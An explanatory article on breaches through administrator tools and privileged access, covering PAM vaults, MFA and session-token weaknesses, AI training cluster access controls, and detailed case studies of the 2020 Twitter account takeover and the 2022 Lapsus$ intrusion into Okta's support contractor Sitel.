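# Breaches through administrator tools and privileged access systems

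## What administrator access is and how it is controlled

A system administrator keeps an organisation's computers running, which includes installing software, creating accounts for new staff, restoring lost files and resetting forgotten passwords. This work requires powers beyond those of an ordinary user, who can open her own mail and any folders her colleagues share with her. An administrator can open anybody's files, change who else may open them, set a new password on another person's account and log in as that person, switch off security software, and delete the logs that record these actions. In a breach through administrator access, the attacker either takes some of these powers from an administrator or is already an administrator. Such an attacker often needs no further technical trick, because the systems are designed to carry out an administrator's commands.

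An attacker who takes over a system administrator's account may be able to reach any system and any data in the organisation, according to *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Many administrators, though, control only a single database or one office's laptops, and much defensive work goes into keeping their access that limited.

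### Where the power sits

The most familiar form of administrator access is the privileged account, which can change systems, permissions or other people's accounts. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a since-archived draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the access these accounts give as "elevated, often unrestricted", and lists espionage, sabotage and ransom among attackers' uses for it. A local administrator account controls one machine, while a domain administrator account controls the directory that lists a company's users and computers, and through it nearly everything the company runs.

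An internal admin tool is a company's own application that staff use to manage customer or user accounts. Twitter's is the best-known example. A support agent at a social network may have no privileged account on any server but still be able to change the email address on a customer's profile from a web page, which is enough to give someone else control of the profile. Companies can easily overlook these tools when counting their administrators, because the people who use them work on a help desk, sometimes for a contractor, and don't have "administrator" in their job titles.

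Companies buy privileged access management (PAM) products to control privileged accounts. These products store administrator credentials, hand them out under rules, and often carry or record the sessions in which administrators use them. The vault stores the passwords, keys and other secrets. SC Media's *What Is Privileged Access Management?* explains that the vault changes passwords on a schedule, and that a proxy between the administrator and the target machine can supply the password, log keystrokes and cut off suspicious sessions. This is a real improvement on keeping passwords in spreadsheets, but it puts the credentials in one place. SC Media notes that "whoever can administer the vault has effective access to everything it manages". The vault also doesn't protect any account that the company forgot to put in it.

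The management plane consists of the systems that create, configure and control other machines. One example is VMware vCenter, which runs the virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical servers) in many corporate data centres. Someone with full rights in vCenter can copy a virtual machine's disk or switch the machine off without having an account on it. Identity providers, such as Okta, have a similar role for users. These services handle logins for many other applications, so their administrators can decide which user each login represents in all of them. CISA points out that attackers target identity servers because controlling one lets them create new accounts or take over existing ones.

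### One login, step by step

Suppose an administrator signs in to a PAM console with a password. The server compares it with a scrambled version it keeps on file. Scrambling helps protect the password if someone steals the file, but not if she types it into a convincing copy of the login page, so the console also asks for a second factor.

CISA ranks codes sent by text message as the weakest option. An attacker can persuade the phone company to move the administrator's number to a new SIM card, exploit flaws in the protocol that phone networks use between themselves, or use a fake login page to collect the code and pass it to the real one. The last method also works against the six-digit codes that a phone app generates. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the July 2025 edition of the agency's login guidelines, explains that typing a code by hand does not tie it to a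 particular session, so an impostor can relay it.

With push approval, her phone shows a prompt and she taps "approve". An attacker who already has the password can send prompt after prompt until she taps by accident or to make them stop. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching* calls this "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing" (MFA is multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than one kind of proof). Number matching partly addresses this by showing a number on the login screen that she has to enter on the phone, which she cannot do for a login she did not start. NIST no longer accepts a tap alone. A fake page can show her the number too, and CISA still classes number matching as open to phishing.

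A security key is a small device that an administrator plugs into her laptop to log in. Under WebAuthn, the standard that most of these keys follow, the secret used for the login depends on the verified address of the site. A look-alike address has no matching secret, so the key gives the impostor nothing it could relay to the real site to log in. NIST requires a phishing-resistant login to protect the user "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Security keys meet that requirement, but passwords, text codes and app codes do not. CISA lists system administrators among the people who should get such keys first.

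All of this takes her perhaps ten seconds, which is too long to repeat at every click. So once she is in, the server gives her browser a session token, which is data that a browser or program presents to show that its user has already logged in. In a browser it is usually a cookie. NIST's *Session Management* requires a random secret of at least 64 bits, which the browser or program must have for the session to continue. The server accepts the common form, a "bearer" token, from whoever presents it.

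A thief who copies the session token does not have to pass the password, phone or security key checks, because the server made them when the user logged in and accepts the token as a record that the user passed. Guessing 64 random bits is impractical, but copying them may take only malware on the laptop or a carelessly handled file that contains the cookie. Programs that act on a user's behalf have their own tokens, which can stay valid long after the user closes the application. NIST tells services not to treat such a token as evidence that the user is present.

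Services can limit a thief's opportunity by ending a session after a fixed time or a period of inactivity, or by requiring a fresh login before a dangerous action. A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, makes the laptop prove that it holds a key locked in its own hardware, so a copied cookie fails on another machine. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft that NIST prepared with CISA and the National Security Agency, still calls that technology emerging. It also warns that where each service checks tokens by itself, without consulting a central list, shutting off every access token of one user becomes "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". Binding a session to a laptop does little if the intruder is working from that laptop. Similarly, SC Media points out that vaults do not stop an attacker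 on a compromised machine from hijacking the session itself.

### Limits on the power

A service account is an account meant for software, such as a backup program that logs in to every database each night. Because no one is there to touch a security key, the program usually relies on a stored password or token, and anyone who finds it can often use it too. SC Media describes service accounts as numerous and often poorly controlled. Programs can be changed to fetch their passwords and tokens from a vault when they need them, but organizations tend to leave old programs unchanged.

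For people, the main difficulty is standing privilege, meaning administrator rights that an account holds all the time. A database engineer who needs full rights for two repairs a month has standing privilege if she keeps them between repairs. Just-in-time access grants the rights only for a stated task and a short period, so she would file a request naming the repair and receive the rights for, say, two hours. An intruder on her laptop can file a request as easily as she can, so the protection depends on who examines it, and some companies have software approve low-risk requests automatically. A related and much older rule has administrators do their ordinary work from an ordinary account, so that a malicious email attachment does not open with full rights. FedRAMP's *Access Control* reproduces this rule from NIST's catalogue of security controls for use with US government cloud services.

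Multi-party approval means that a dangerous action needs the consent of at least one other authorised person. Deleting a company's backups, for instance, might take two administrators. NIST calls this dual authorization. The text of the control, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, presents it as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. NIST's full catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, has separate versions for changing configurations, destroying backups and wiping storage media. Of all the measures here, this one most directly addresses a dishonest administrator, who could still log in with a security key. Waiting for approval causes delay, and NIST advises caution where safety depends on an immediate response.

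Emergency or "break-glass" access is for situations such as the PAM system failing during an outage. The engineer on call takes a security key from a safe and uses an account that skips the approvals. SC Media argues that this account has to work without the PAM system, and that its use should produce more logging than a normal session and be followed by a compulsory review. The account is unavoidably a standing privilege, and an attacker who finds it can skip the approvals too.

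### An AI training cluster

The machines that train AI models have the same structure. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a NIST guide to large scientific and technical clusters, divides such a system into four zones. One contains the compute nodes, from a few to tens of thousands, many of them with accelerators, the chips (typically graphics processors) that do the arithmetic of training. A storage zone holds data and results. In AI work the results include checkpoints, which are copies of a half-trained model saved so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing, and eventually the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Users enter through an access zone. Administrators work in a management zone, where the job scheduler assigns work to machines, and from there they configure nodes, storage, networks, user identities and auditing.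 An administrator of the whole cluster can therefore reach every part of it, including the stored weights. Guo and colleagues write that, in terms of administrator privilege, nobody can effectively separate the storage from the machines it serves. The operating system on each node enforces the rules on who may read which file, and a rogue machine that attaches itself to the file system gains complete control of the data.

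Operators do limit this reach. HPCwire (2023) reported that administrators at MIT must pass through the access zone before they can log in to the management zone. It also reported that the university had abolished direct use of "root", the account with full control of such machines. Administrators there instead run privileged commands one at a time through a program that records them. OpenAI regards weights as an attractive target because of what they cost to produce, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. The company has published an outline of its own controls, which run on clusters managed with Kubernetes, a widely used management plane. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists time-limited access for researchers and multi-party approval for infrastructure changes among them. Outsiders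 cannot tell from the company's description of its design how many people can bypass the rules. Public guidance has started to address the problem explicitly. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 of NIST's controls to high-performance computing and gave the protection of AI models as one reason.

### Reading a breach

Four questions take apart any breach of this kind.

1. How did the attacker get in? The answer may be a stolen password or token, a persuaded employee, a zero-day (a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has released a fix), or a job at the company.
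2. How did the attacker reach an administrative function? Sometimes the first login is already enough. In other cases the intruder starts with an ordinary account and has to find a better one, and a defender still has a chance to stop the attack in between.
3. What did the attacker do with it? What the access allowed is often far more than what the attacker did, and accounts of a breach tend to blur the two.
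4. How did the breach come to light? An alarm, a customer's complaint and the attacker's own boast say very different things about the victim's defences. So does the dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and the intruder's discovery.

The answers depend on how reliable and complete the sources are. Official inquiries can compel testimony and documents, so they give the fullest account of how an organisation actually managed its access. But they are also written for a purpose, whether to justify a penalty or to defend an agency, and officials may withhold the most important passages to keep them secret. In a criminal case, the defence can challenge the evidence, though a guilty plea cuts that short. Prosecutors prove what the charge requires and don't examine the rest of the security failure. They also have some reason to give a high estimate of the damage.

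Intruders talk early and in detail, often with screenshots. They exaggerate, but they have no interest in protecting the company and are sometimes the only source to mention an embarrassing shortcut. The company has the logs, and its post-mortem is usually accurate on sequence and timing. It tends to describe the scope of the breach narrowly, particularly in the first version, which customers and shareholders will read. A forensic report by an outside firm gives more technical detail, but the client normally sets its limits and the firm may sell the remedy. The investigators can also work only from logs that survived, which is a serious limit because an intruder with administrator access can delete them.

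Incident counts cover many breaches, but they include only what victims reported or what one security firm's customers suffered, so they miss intrusions that nobody noticed. They also rarely have a separate category for administrator access. Controlled tests come closest to measuring whether a particular defence works, because the tester knows what the attack was. However, the tester chooses that attack, and a real intruder may try a different one.

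## The 2020 Twitter takeover, as a regulator reconstructed it

On 15 July 2020 the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and many others promised to double any bitcoin that followers sent to a certain address. Hackers had phoned Twitter employees, obtained their logins and used the company's internal admin tool to take over the accounts. The fullest official explanation of how they did it comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies.

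The New York Department of Financial Services did not supervise Twitter, but it did supervise cryptocurrency firms whose accounts the hackers had also hijacked. Governor Andrew Cuomo told the department to investigate shortly after the attack, according to *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020), a client memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The department released its report on 14 October, less than three weeks before the presidential election, and included "Implications for Election Security" in the title.

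### From a phone call to the support tool

On the afternoon of 14 July, the hackers began phoning several Twitter employees. They claimed to be from the company's IT help desk, following up a reported fault in the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that staff use to reach internal systems from home. The pretext was plausible because VPN trouble had been common at Twitter since the switch to remote work. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* reported that the hackers also used personal details about the people they phoned, probably gathered from LinkedIn and similar sites.

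They directed each employee to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page at a similar web address. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes the department's description of the next few moments, which amount to a relay:

1. The employee typed a username and password into the false page.
2. The hackers entered the same details into Twitter's real page at the same time.
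3. Twitter's system received a correct password and asked the employee to confirm the login with a second factor.
4. Some of the employees confirmed it, which let the hackers in.

The second factor failed because it confirmed only that the right employee had approved a login, not that the login was her own. She had just typed her password, so she expected a request to confirm the login. The hackers, unlike the intruder at Uber in 2022, therefore did not have to wear anyone down with repeated prompts.

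News accounts differ on what the employees saw. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* described the notification as a fake that came from the phishing page, while CPO Magazine wrote of codes sent by text message. The department wrote that the false login "generated an MFA notification requesting that the employees authenticate themselves", which means the request was real and came from Twitter's own system. Twitter's engineers later wrote that staff had until then used text messages or authenticator apps, and a relay works against both.

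The first employee the hackers deceived did not have access to the account-management tool. They used that employee's login to search Twitter's intranet, where they found pages explaining how to get into other internal applications, and worked out which colleagues had the access they wanted. On 15 July they phoned those colleagues with the same story. SecurityWeek reported that some of them handled sensitive legal requests from around the world. Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*, reported that four employees gave up their logins. The department found no evidence that any of them had knowingly helped the hackers.

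About 24 hours passed between the first calls and the takeover of the famous accounts. Twitter had some chance to interrupt the attack, because several employees distrusted the callers and reported them to the company's internal fraud monitoring team. TechTarget noted that the department did not specify what the team did with the reports. The reports may also have come too late to matter, since CPO Magazine dated Twitter's first warning to 15 July, after the hackers had begun reading the intranet.

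### What the tool could do to an account

Twitter's support staff can change the email address on an account, because a user who has forgotten her password and lost access to her email cannot use the normal reset link. The hackers used this ability to change the address on other people's accounts, then started a password reset and logged in with a password of their own. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) confirmed that they reset the password and logged in for 45 accounts.

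A strong password did not protect an account, because the hackers replaced it rather than guessing or stealing it. A second factor had a similar weakness. It protects against a stranger who knows the password, but a support desk that lets people back in after they lose a phone must have some way around it. Twitter's posts about the incident do not describe the steps for an account with a second factor switched on, but the department wrote that the tools allowed the hackers "to take over any Twitter user's account".

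The hackers used their access on far fewer accounts than they could have reached. Twitter said they targeted 130 accounts and tweeted from 45 of them. They opened the private message inboxes of up to 36, including one that belonged to an elected official in the Netherlands. They also downloaded the stored data of seven accounts, though Twitter had first said "up to eight".

The hackers began with "OG" usernames, short or early names that collectors pay for. They were discussing sales of these names before noon on 15 July, and just before 2 p.m. they hijacked several such accounts and posted screenshots of the internal tool. Over the next couple of hours they moved on to cryptocurrency traders and exchanges, including Binance, Coinbase and Gemini, and then to public figures and large companies with millions of followers. The scam brought in about $118,000, a small sum for control of a presidential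 candidate's account. The department dwelt on what a more ambitious attacker might have done, noting that in 2013 a false tweet about an attack on the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hijacked account, briefly cut the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion.

### Regaining control

The hackers controlled some of Twitter's best-known accounts and staff logins that could be used to take over more. Twitter's incident team locked the hijacked accounts and revoked access to internal systems. It also stopped many other users from tweeting or changing their passwords, and locked accounts whose passwords had changed recently, in case they had been hijacked too. Most verified (blue-tick) accounts could not tweet for several hours. According to CPO Magazine, Twitter had removed the hackers' VPN access by 8:41 p.m., more than six and a half hours after the screenshots of its tool appeared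 in public.

Restoring staff access took much longer. The attackers had impersonated Twitter's help desk over the phone, so the company could not simply call employees and give them new passwords. Engadget's *Twitter's changes since the June attack include requiring security keys*, drawing on reporting by Wired, described employees proving their identity and changing their passwords in front of their managers. At the end of July, Twitter was still restricting its internal tools, and it warned users that support requests, reports of abusive tweets and developer applications would take longer.

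A later complaint by Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, says that the company shut every employee out of its systems for days and paused hiring for about a month. Twitter wrote only that it had "significantly limited" access, while the department described access as "severely limited or revoked". By all three accounts the response was broad, because Twitter could not quickly tell which logins were still safe. A company with narrower access and better logs would have fewer people to lock out in the same situation.

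### What the department found, and what it wanted

The department reported that Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019 and that senior managers were not involved enough in security. It faulted the company's access controls, identity management and monitoring. It also criticised the second login factor on the admin tools and named two measures that could have prevented the attack: hardware security keys and a rule requiring a second employee to approve high-level administrative actions.

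The case for the keys is strong, because they would have protected even an employee who believed every word of the phone call.

A second approver is a less certain remedy. The hackers deceived four employees, and with two logins that could use the tool, they might have approved their own requests. But there is some evidence for the idea. CPO Magazine reported that the hackers' 52 further requests for users' stored data all failed because Twitter's policy was to follow up such requests by hand before releasing anything. A human check outside the hackers' control therefore stopped 52 of 59 attempts, while no comparable check applied to changing an email address.

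Twitter's lack of a chief information security officer is harder to connect with the breach, because a plausible caller can also deceive an employee at a company with a full security leadership. Still, it suggests that nobody senior was pressing for better controls, and the department noted that Twitter had added none after the pandemic began.

The department established much that Twitter had not made public. In July the company had spoken of "a small number of employees", said that it was deliberately limiting what it disclosed, and promised a later technical report. The regulator's account supplied the pretext, the relay, the search through the intranet and a timeline precise to the minute. These parts deserve the most trust because they are specific, Twitter was in a position to dispute them, and its own post of 30 July describes the same two stages, in which the attackers targeted first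 employees without access to the tool and then employees with it.

The report's judgements need more care, because the department was also arguing for a law. It proposed a council to designate "systemically important" social media companies, as US authorities do with the largest banks, and a specialist agency to supervise them. Its superintendent, Linda Lacewell, said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that "self-regulation is not the answer." Sullivan & Cromwell observed that the department offered its own cybersecurity rule as the model, had been trying for years to become a leader in cybersecurity regulation, and would probably seek a role in any new regime.

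That aim shows in the standards the department applied to Twitter. It measured the company against a rule for the financial sector. ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack* explains that the rule covers financial institutions with a New York licence and the outside firms that serve them. The department also criticised Twitter for adding no controls since March, citing guidance it had sent to the companies it regulates. Falling short of these standards did not breach any duty Twitter had as a social network, though a security expert might well endorse them.

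The regulator also cited the cryptocurrency firms as proof that regulation works, since they had blocked thousands of payments to the hackers' addresses. The firms acted quickly and spared their customers losses. But blocking payments to a widely publicized address is a different task from recognizing a fraudulent caller who knows your name and your VPN trouble, so the firms' success is little evidence of how their own help desks would have fared.

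The regulator described the hackers as "unsophisticated cyber crooks" and compared them to David felling Goliath. An easy attack strengthens the case for regulation. Twitter called the same events "a significant and concerted attempt to mislead certain employees", which makes the company look less careless. The record supports a view between these two. The hackers used no malware and no software flaw, but they built a convincing fake site, relayed employees' logins in real time while keeping them on the phone, and used internal documents to work out whom to call next.

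### Whether the fixes held

In September 2020 Twitter announced that it was issuing phishing-resistant security keys and requiring employees to log in with them, work that it said had begun before the attack. By October 2021 the whole workforce had the keys. Vumetric's *Twitter employees required to use security keys after 2020 hack* (2021) reported that the migration from text messages and authenticator apps took less than three months. According to InfoQ (2021), Twitter gave everyone two keys, one as a backup, announced a cutover date in advance, and switched off the older methods for internal systems when about 90% of staff had enrolled. Switching them off is essential, because a caller could otherwise ask an employee to fall back on a text message. InfoQ's account comes from Twitter's own engineers, but it is concrete, and the measures it describes address the weakness that the hackers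 had exploited.

The other problem was how much a login allowed someone to do. On 30 July 2020 Twitter wrote that access to its support tools was "strictly limited" and that it regularly audited permissions. Two months later Wired reported that one of the first things Twitter realised after the attack was that too many people had too much access. Parag Agrawal, then chief technology officer, told the magazine that the access and trust granted to people with these tools was "substantially lower today". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already accused Twitter in 2011 of giving too many employees administrative control between 2006 and 2009, and had ordered it to run a proper security programme.

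Zatko, a well-known hacker often called Mudge, disputed Agrawal's assurance. Chief executive Jack Dorsey had recruited him after the attack, and he started as Twitter's security lead in November 2020. Agrawal, who was chief executive by then, dismissed him in January 2022. That year the nonprofit law firm Whistleblower Aid submitted an 84-page disclosure on his behalf. *The Twitter Whistleblower Documents* (Hendrix, 2022) lists the recipients as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the FTC, the Department of Justice and Congress.

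Much of the disclosure concerns the production environment, the live systems that run the service and hold its users' data. Zatko said that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees had access to it, and that the number was rising. He blamed the way the company built software. Large technology firms usually have engineers write and test code on separate systems with artificial data, but Twitter's engineers tested on the live service, so they needed access to it for everyday work.

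During the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Peiter Zatko worried that an employee who sympathised with the rioters might tamper with the platform, and he asked the head of engineering how to seal off the production systems (CNN, 2022). According to Whistleblower Aid, he learned that this was impossible. All engineers had some form of access, and Twitter kept no log of who had entered the systems or what they had done there. Twitter's new security keys did not protect against insider threats. The company had reason to take such threats seriously, because in 2019 two former employees were accused of acting as agents of Saudi Arabia.

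Zatko also said that Twitter had more than 40 security incidents in 2020, 70% of which involved access control. The company classed 20 of the incidents as breaches, he said, and all but two of those involved access control.

If these claims are right, Twitter had closed the route the hackers took but left much of the underlying exposure in place. The claims do not quite contradict what Agrawal told Wired. He was talking about people with access to "these tools", in an article about the attack on the support tools, while Zatko's main evidence is about engineers and production systems. Twitter could have cut the number of support staff who could reset an account while thousands of engineers kept their access to the underlying servers. A reader of Wired would probably still have been reassured about both kinds of access.

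Twitter rejected the complaint. Columbia Journalism Review, citing the Washington Post, reported that the company called the allegations "riddled with inaccuracies" and said it had "tightened up" security since 2020 and had rules about who could access its systems. Someone familiar with Zatko's time at Twitter told the Post that the company had investigated his claims and found them sensationalistic and without merit. Having rules is a weak answer to the complaint about access, because those rules could still give access to half the staff.

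Zatko's account carries weight because he ran security, interviewed about 40 employees and inspected systems himself. It also calls for caution because he had lost his job, was eligible for a financial reward under the whistleblower rules, and made his claims through a filing in which his lawyers sought to show that Twitter had broken the law. His retelling of the 2020 attack is less precise than the regulator's. He says the hackers simply asked for passwords, and he omits the relay of the second factor. The Post's story, carried by the Press Herald, reported that the FTC was reviewing the allegations and that the newspaper had interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees. An inspector with legal powers could quickly confirm or refute Zatko's claim that production had no logs, but the New York department had finished its work before he arrived.

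### The court cases

The criminal cases add detail about the hackers and the money but very little about Twitter's controls. In 2020, SecurityWeek named a 17-year-old from Tampa as the alleged leader, and a 19-year-old from Britain and a 22-year-old from Orlando as alleged participants. The most detailed later record concerns another Briton, Joseph James O'Connor, whom Spanish police arrested in 2021 and Spain extradited to the United States in April 2023. He pleaded guilty the following month, so no trial tested the evidence about how the group had used Twitter's tool. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

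His pleas covered two groups of offences, according to *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors* (Hill, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London. The first was the hijacking of prominent social media accounts, which brought in just over 12.86 bitcoin through 426 transfers on 15 and 16 July 2020. The second was the 2019 theft of cryptocurrency worth $784,000 from a Manhattan company, after the thieves gained control of its executives' mobile phones. O'Connor agreed to forfeit about $794,000 as his own gain from the money-laundering conspiracy, and an American judge ordered him to pay his victims nearly $2.2 million.

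In November 2025 British prosecutors obtained an order for cryptocurrency then worth about £4.1 million. O'Connor controlled the accounts that held it, which were in the names of two men he had met while playing Call of Duty. One of them said he had opened an account in exchange for £30. A typical headline, *UK orders Twitter hacker to repay $5.4 million in Bitcoin* (2025), could lead readers to conclude that this was the money from the Twitter scam.

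The judgment does not support that. Police traced most of the funds to deposits in February and March 2020, months before the hackers phoned Twitter. Two transfers arrived through anonymous exchanges about a week after the hack, but they totalled about 61 bitcoin, nearly five times what the scam had taken. The police could not trace the money to its original source, but they did not have to. Under British law, a court can order recovery once it is satisfied that property came from unlawful conduct, without identifying the particular crime. Hill relied on the borrowed names, the services O'Connor had used to disguise the trail, his admitted offences and his failure to show any lawful income that could account for the sum.

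## Lapsus$ and Okta's outsourced support staff in 2022

On 22 March 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ published screenshots from inside the identity provider Okta. The group had taken them two months earlier on the computer of a support engineer who handled Okta's customer queries but worked for Sitel, a customer service contractor that also owned the computer. Twitter could examine its own machines after its 2020 breach, but Okta and its customers had to rely on Sitel to find out what had happened.

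### How Lapsus$ got into companies

The fullest official account of Lapsus$ is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major cyberattacks and recommended improvements. According to the Board, Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. They ran a public Telegram channel with tens of thousands of followers, where they announced attacks, advertised for insiders and held polls on whom to attack next. Lapsus$ claimed to want only money, but the Board thought fame, amusement and politics might also have motivated the group. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but other experts said some victims had.

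The Board found no use of zero-days. The attackers often bought working logins. Criminals infect computers with malware that copies saved passwords and session cookies, then sell what they collect. An attacker with little skill can get started for a few thousand dollars.

If the victim's second factor was a code sent by text message, the attackers could use a SIM swap, which moves a phone number to a SIM card in someone else's phone. Lapsus$ took over the accounts of phone company employees and contractors and made the swap through the company's customer management tools. These are internal admin tools, like the one at Twitter, and a single change in them exposes the victim's accounts at every service that texts login codes to that number. In one case, Lapsus$ targeted the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department personnel but failed because those accounts had extra protections.

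The group also paid insiders. It offered phone company staff as much as $20,000 a week to carry out SIM swaps, although a researcher told the Board that some shop employees did it for $500 to $1,000. Some insiders gave the attackers their logins or approved a second-factor request for them.

The attackers could exploit support procedures without bribing anyone. They phoned a help desk, pretended to be an employee, answered the security questions with details they had gathered beforehand, and persuaded the staff to reset the login. They also sent service providers fake emergency requests for customer data. US law lets providers release such data quickly to the authorities when someone's life is in danger, but the Board found that many had no reliable way to check who was asking.

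After getting in, the attackers usually needed a more powerful account. One security company estimated for the Board that 40% to 60% of Lapsus$ intrusions involved exploiting Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service. Attackers also searched chats, code repositories and shared folders for passwords.

The Board chose not to distinguish Lapsus$ from related groups because members moved between them and experts disagreed about who had done what. Its report is therefore better evidence that these methods work than that Lapsus$ used any specific method in a given breach.

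### The intrusion at Sitel

Sitel had bought another outsourcing company, Sykes, in August 2021, and Sykes supplied Okta with support engineers. According to The Record's *Sitel blames Okta breach on ‘legacy’ network from acquisition*, Sitel traced the breach to the old Sykes network.

Sitel hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and parts of Mandiant's timeline later leaked. IT Pro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation* put the start of the intrusion at 19 January 2022, the date of the first remote connection through the support engineer's account. Okta, citing the forensic firm's report and its own analysis, said the intruder first had access to Sitel's systems on 16 January. Both dates can be right if the intruder used another account first. Dissent (2022), in *Lapsus$ found a spreadsheet of passwords as they breached Okta, documents show*,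 quotes a TechCrunch report that the hackers entered Sitel's network with compromised credentials days before they reached Okta.

Inside the network, the intruder switched off the security software on a machine and downloaded a well-known tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers. According to IT Pro, the stolen credentials gave the intruder a foothold and greater privileges. In the last recorded step, the intruder created a rule that forwarded all email entering and leaving Sitel's environment. Creating such a rule requires administrator rights over the mail system, so the breach extended well beyond one engineer's computer.

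Okta's timeline (Okta, 2022) begins with an alert at 23:18 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 20 January. Someone in an unfamiliar location had tried to add a password to the engineer's Okta account, but the attempt failed because the engineer did not accept the request for a second factor. Okta's security team declared an incident 28 minutes after the alert, and at 00:28 the service desk ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account.

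The second factor worked, but the intruder also had remote control of the engineer's computer, which was already logged in to Okta. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop. With that control, neither a security key at login nor a session tied to the laptop would have kept the intruder out.

Okta later concluded that the intruder had controlled the computer for 25 minutes on 21 January. If that date is also in UTC and the suspension worked, the intruder must have viewed customers' accounts between midnight and 00:28. Okta's staff were already investigating the alert by then. They had seen a failed login, but nothing in Okta's timeline suggests they knew that someone was operating the engineer's computer.

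### What SuperUser allowed

The support engineers did most of their work in SuperUser, an application Okta had built for managing customers' tenants. A tenant is one customer's separate area within Okta, with its own users, login rules and connected applications.

Okta wrote that SuperUser performed "basic management functions" and did not give its users "god-like access". Engineers could not create or delete users, download customer databases or read Okta's source code. Okta's later list of what the intruder had been unable to do gives a better idea of the danger. It includes changing a tenant's configuration, resetting passwords or second factors, and using a support function called "impersonation".

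A password reset at an identity provider can matter more than one at a social network, because an Okta login may give access to a company's email, files and payroll. But if the reset link goes to the user's own mailbox, the intruder also needs access to that mailbox, unless the support tool can change the account's email address, as Twitter's could.

Okta said the intruder was "unable to successfully perform" these actions. SuperUser may have blocked them, in which case the tool's design protected the customers. It is also possible that the intruder did not find the right function before Okta suspended the account, 70 minutes after the first alert. If so, a slower response might have let the intruder succeed.

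SuperUser restricted what an engineer could do in a tenant much more than how many tenants an engineer could open. Sitel's staff opened the tenants of 366 customers in five days of ordinary work. After the breach, Okta promised remedies for part of this problem. It would restrict what support engineers could see and make the tool's use more visible in customers' own logs.

### From 366 customers to two

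Okta's chief security officer gave the company's first public account within hours of the screenshots' release. In *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, Bradbury (2022) described "an unsuccessful attempt" to compromise a support engineer's account and wrote that the Okta service "has not been breached". This was accurate about the failed login on 20 January, but it described the whole event poorly, because an outsider had been inside Okta's support tool.

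The estimate then rose sharply before it fell.

| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | 16 to 21 January | 25 minutes on 21 January |
| Whose activity | All Sitel staff who used SuperUser | One engineer's workstation |
| Customers affected | At most 366 | Two |
| Main evidence | Sitel's forensic report and Okta's logs | A forensic report that Okta commissioned |

In March, Okta knew from Sitel's investigators that the intruder had been in Sitel's environment for five days, but not which support engineers' computers the intruder had used, so it assumed the worst. It searched more than 125,000 log entries for every tenant that any Sitel employee had opened in that time and found 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding January 2022 Compromise* called the number "overinclusive" because it also counted customers whose tenants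 were opened for legitimate support work.

Okta's logs alone could not narrow the number further, because they showed which account had opened a tenant, and the intruder was using the engineer's account on the engineer's own computer. The second forensic firm established when the engineer was using the computer and when the intruder was. It concluded that the intruder had actively controlled a single workstation for 25 consecutive minutes, and Okta reported in April that the intruder had opened two customers' tenants in that time. The intruder had also seen some information in Slack and Jira, which Okta used for messages and tracking work.

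The April figure is the better estimate of actual harm because it is based on evidence of what the intruder did. The March figure was an upper limit, and Okta presented it as one. The second report still has weaknesses. Okta chose and paid the firm that investigated, and it gave the report to the customers it had originally counted as affected, so outsiders had only Okta's summary. The investigators also had to reconstruct events in an environment where the intruder had switched off security software. Customers could compare the findings with the SuperUser logs Okta had sent them. Those logs are a useful check on whether anyone changed a customer's settings, but a weaker check on who viewed them.

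### The spreadsheet

Bill Demirkapi, an independent security researcher, made the leaked Mandiant documents public. They listed a file that the intruder had found on a Sykes system, "DomAdmins-LastPass.xlsx". According to iTnews' *Lapsus$ hackers exploited Okta supplier's security lapses*, many people inferred from the name that somebody had copied the most powerful passwords in the company into an Excel file. LastPass is a password manager, and "DomAdmins" looks like an abbreviation of "domain administrators". The documents also appeared to show the intruder creating new accounts in Sitel's systems as a way back in.

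Sitel Group's *Response Regarding the Lapsus$ Breach* stated that the spreadsheet listed account names from the old Sykes network and gave the dates of password changes, but contained no passwords. Sitel also denied that the file had contributed to the incident.

The public evidence does not settle whether the file contained passwords. The leak revealed the file's name but not its contents, and Sitel could have read the file but had an obvious interest in the answer. Sitel's version is plausible, because the intruder could have obtained administrator credentials with the password-extracting tool, without the spreadsheet. But even without passwords, a list of administrator accounts would show an intruder which accounts are worth stealing, and the dates would show whose passwords have gone unchanged the longest.

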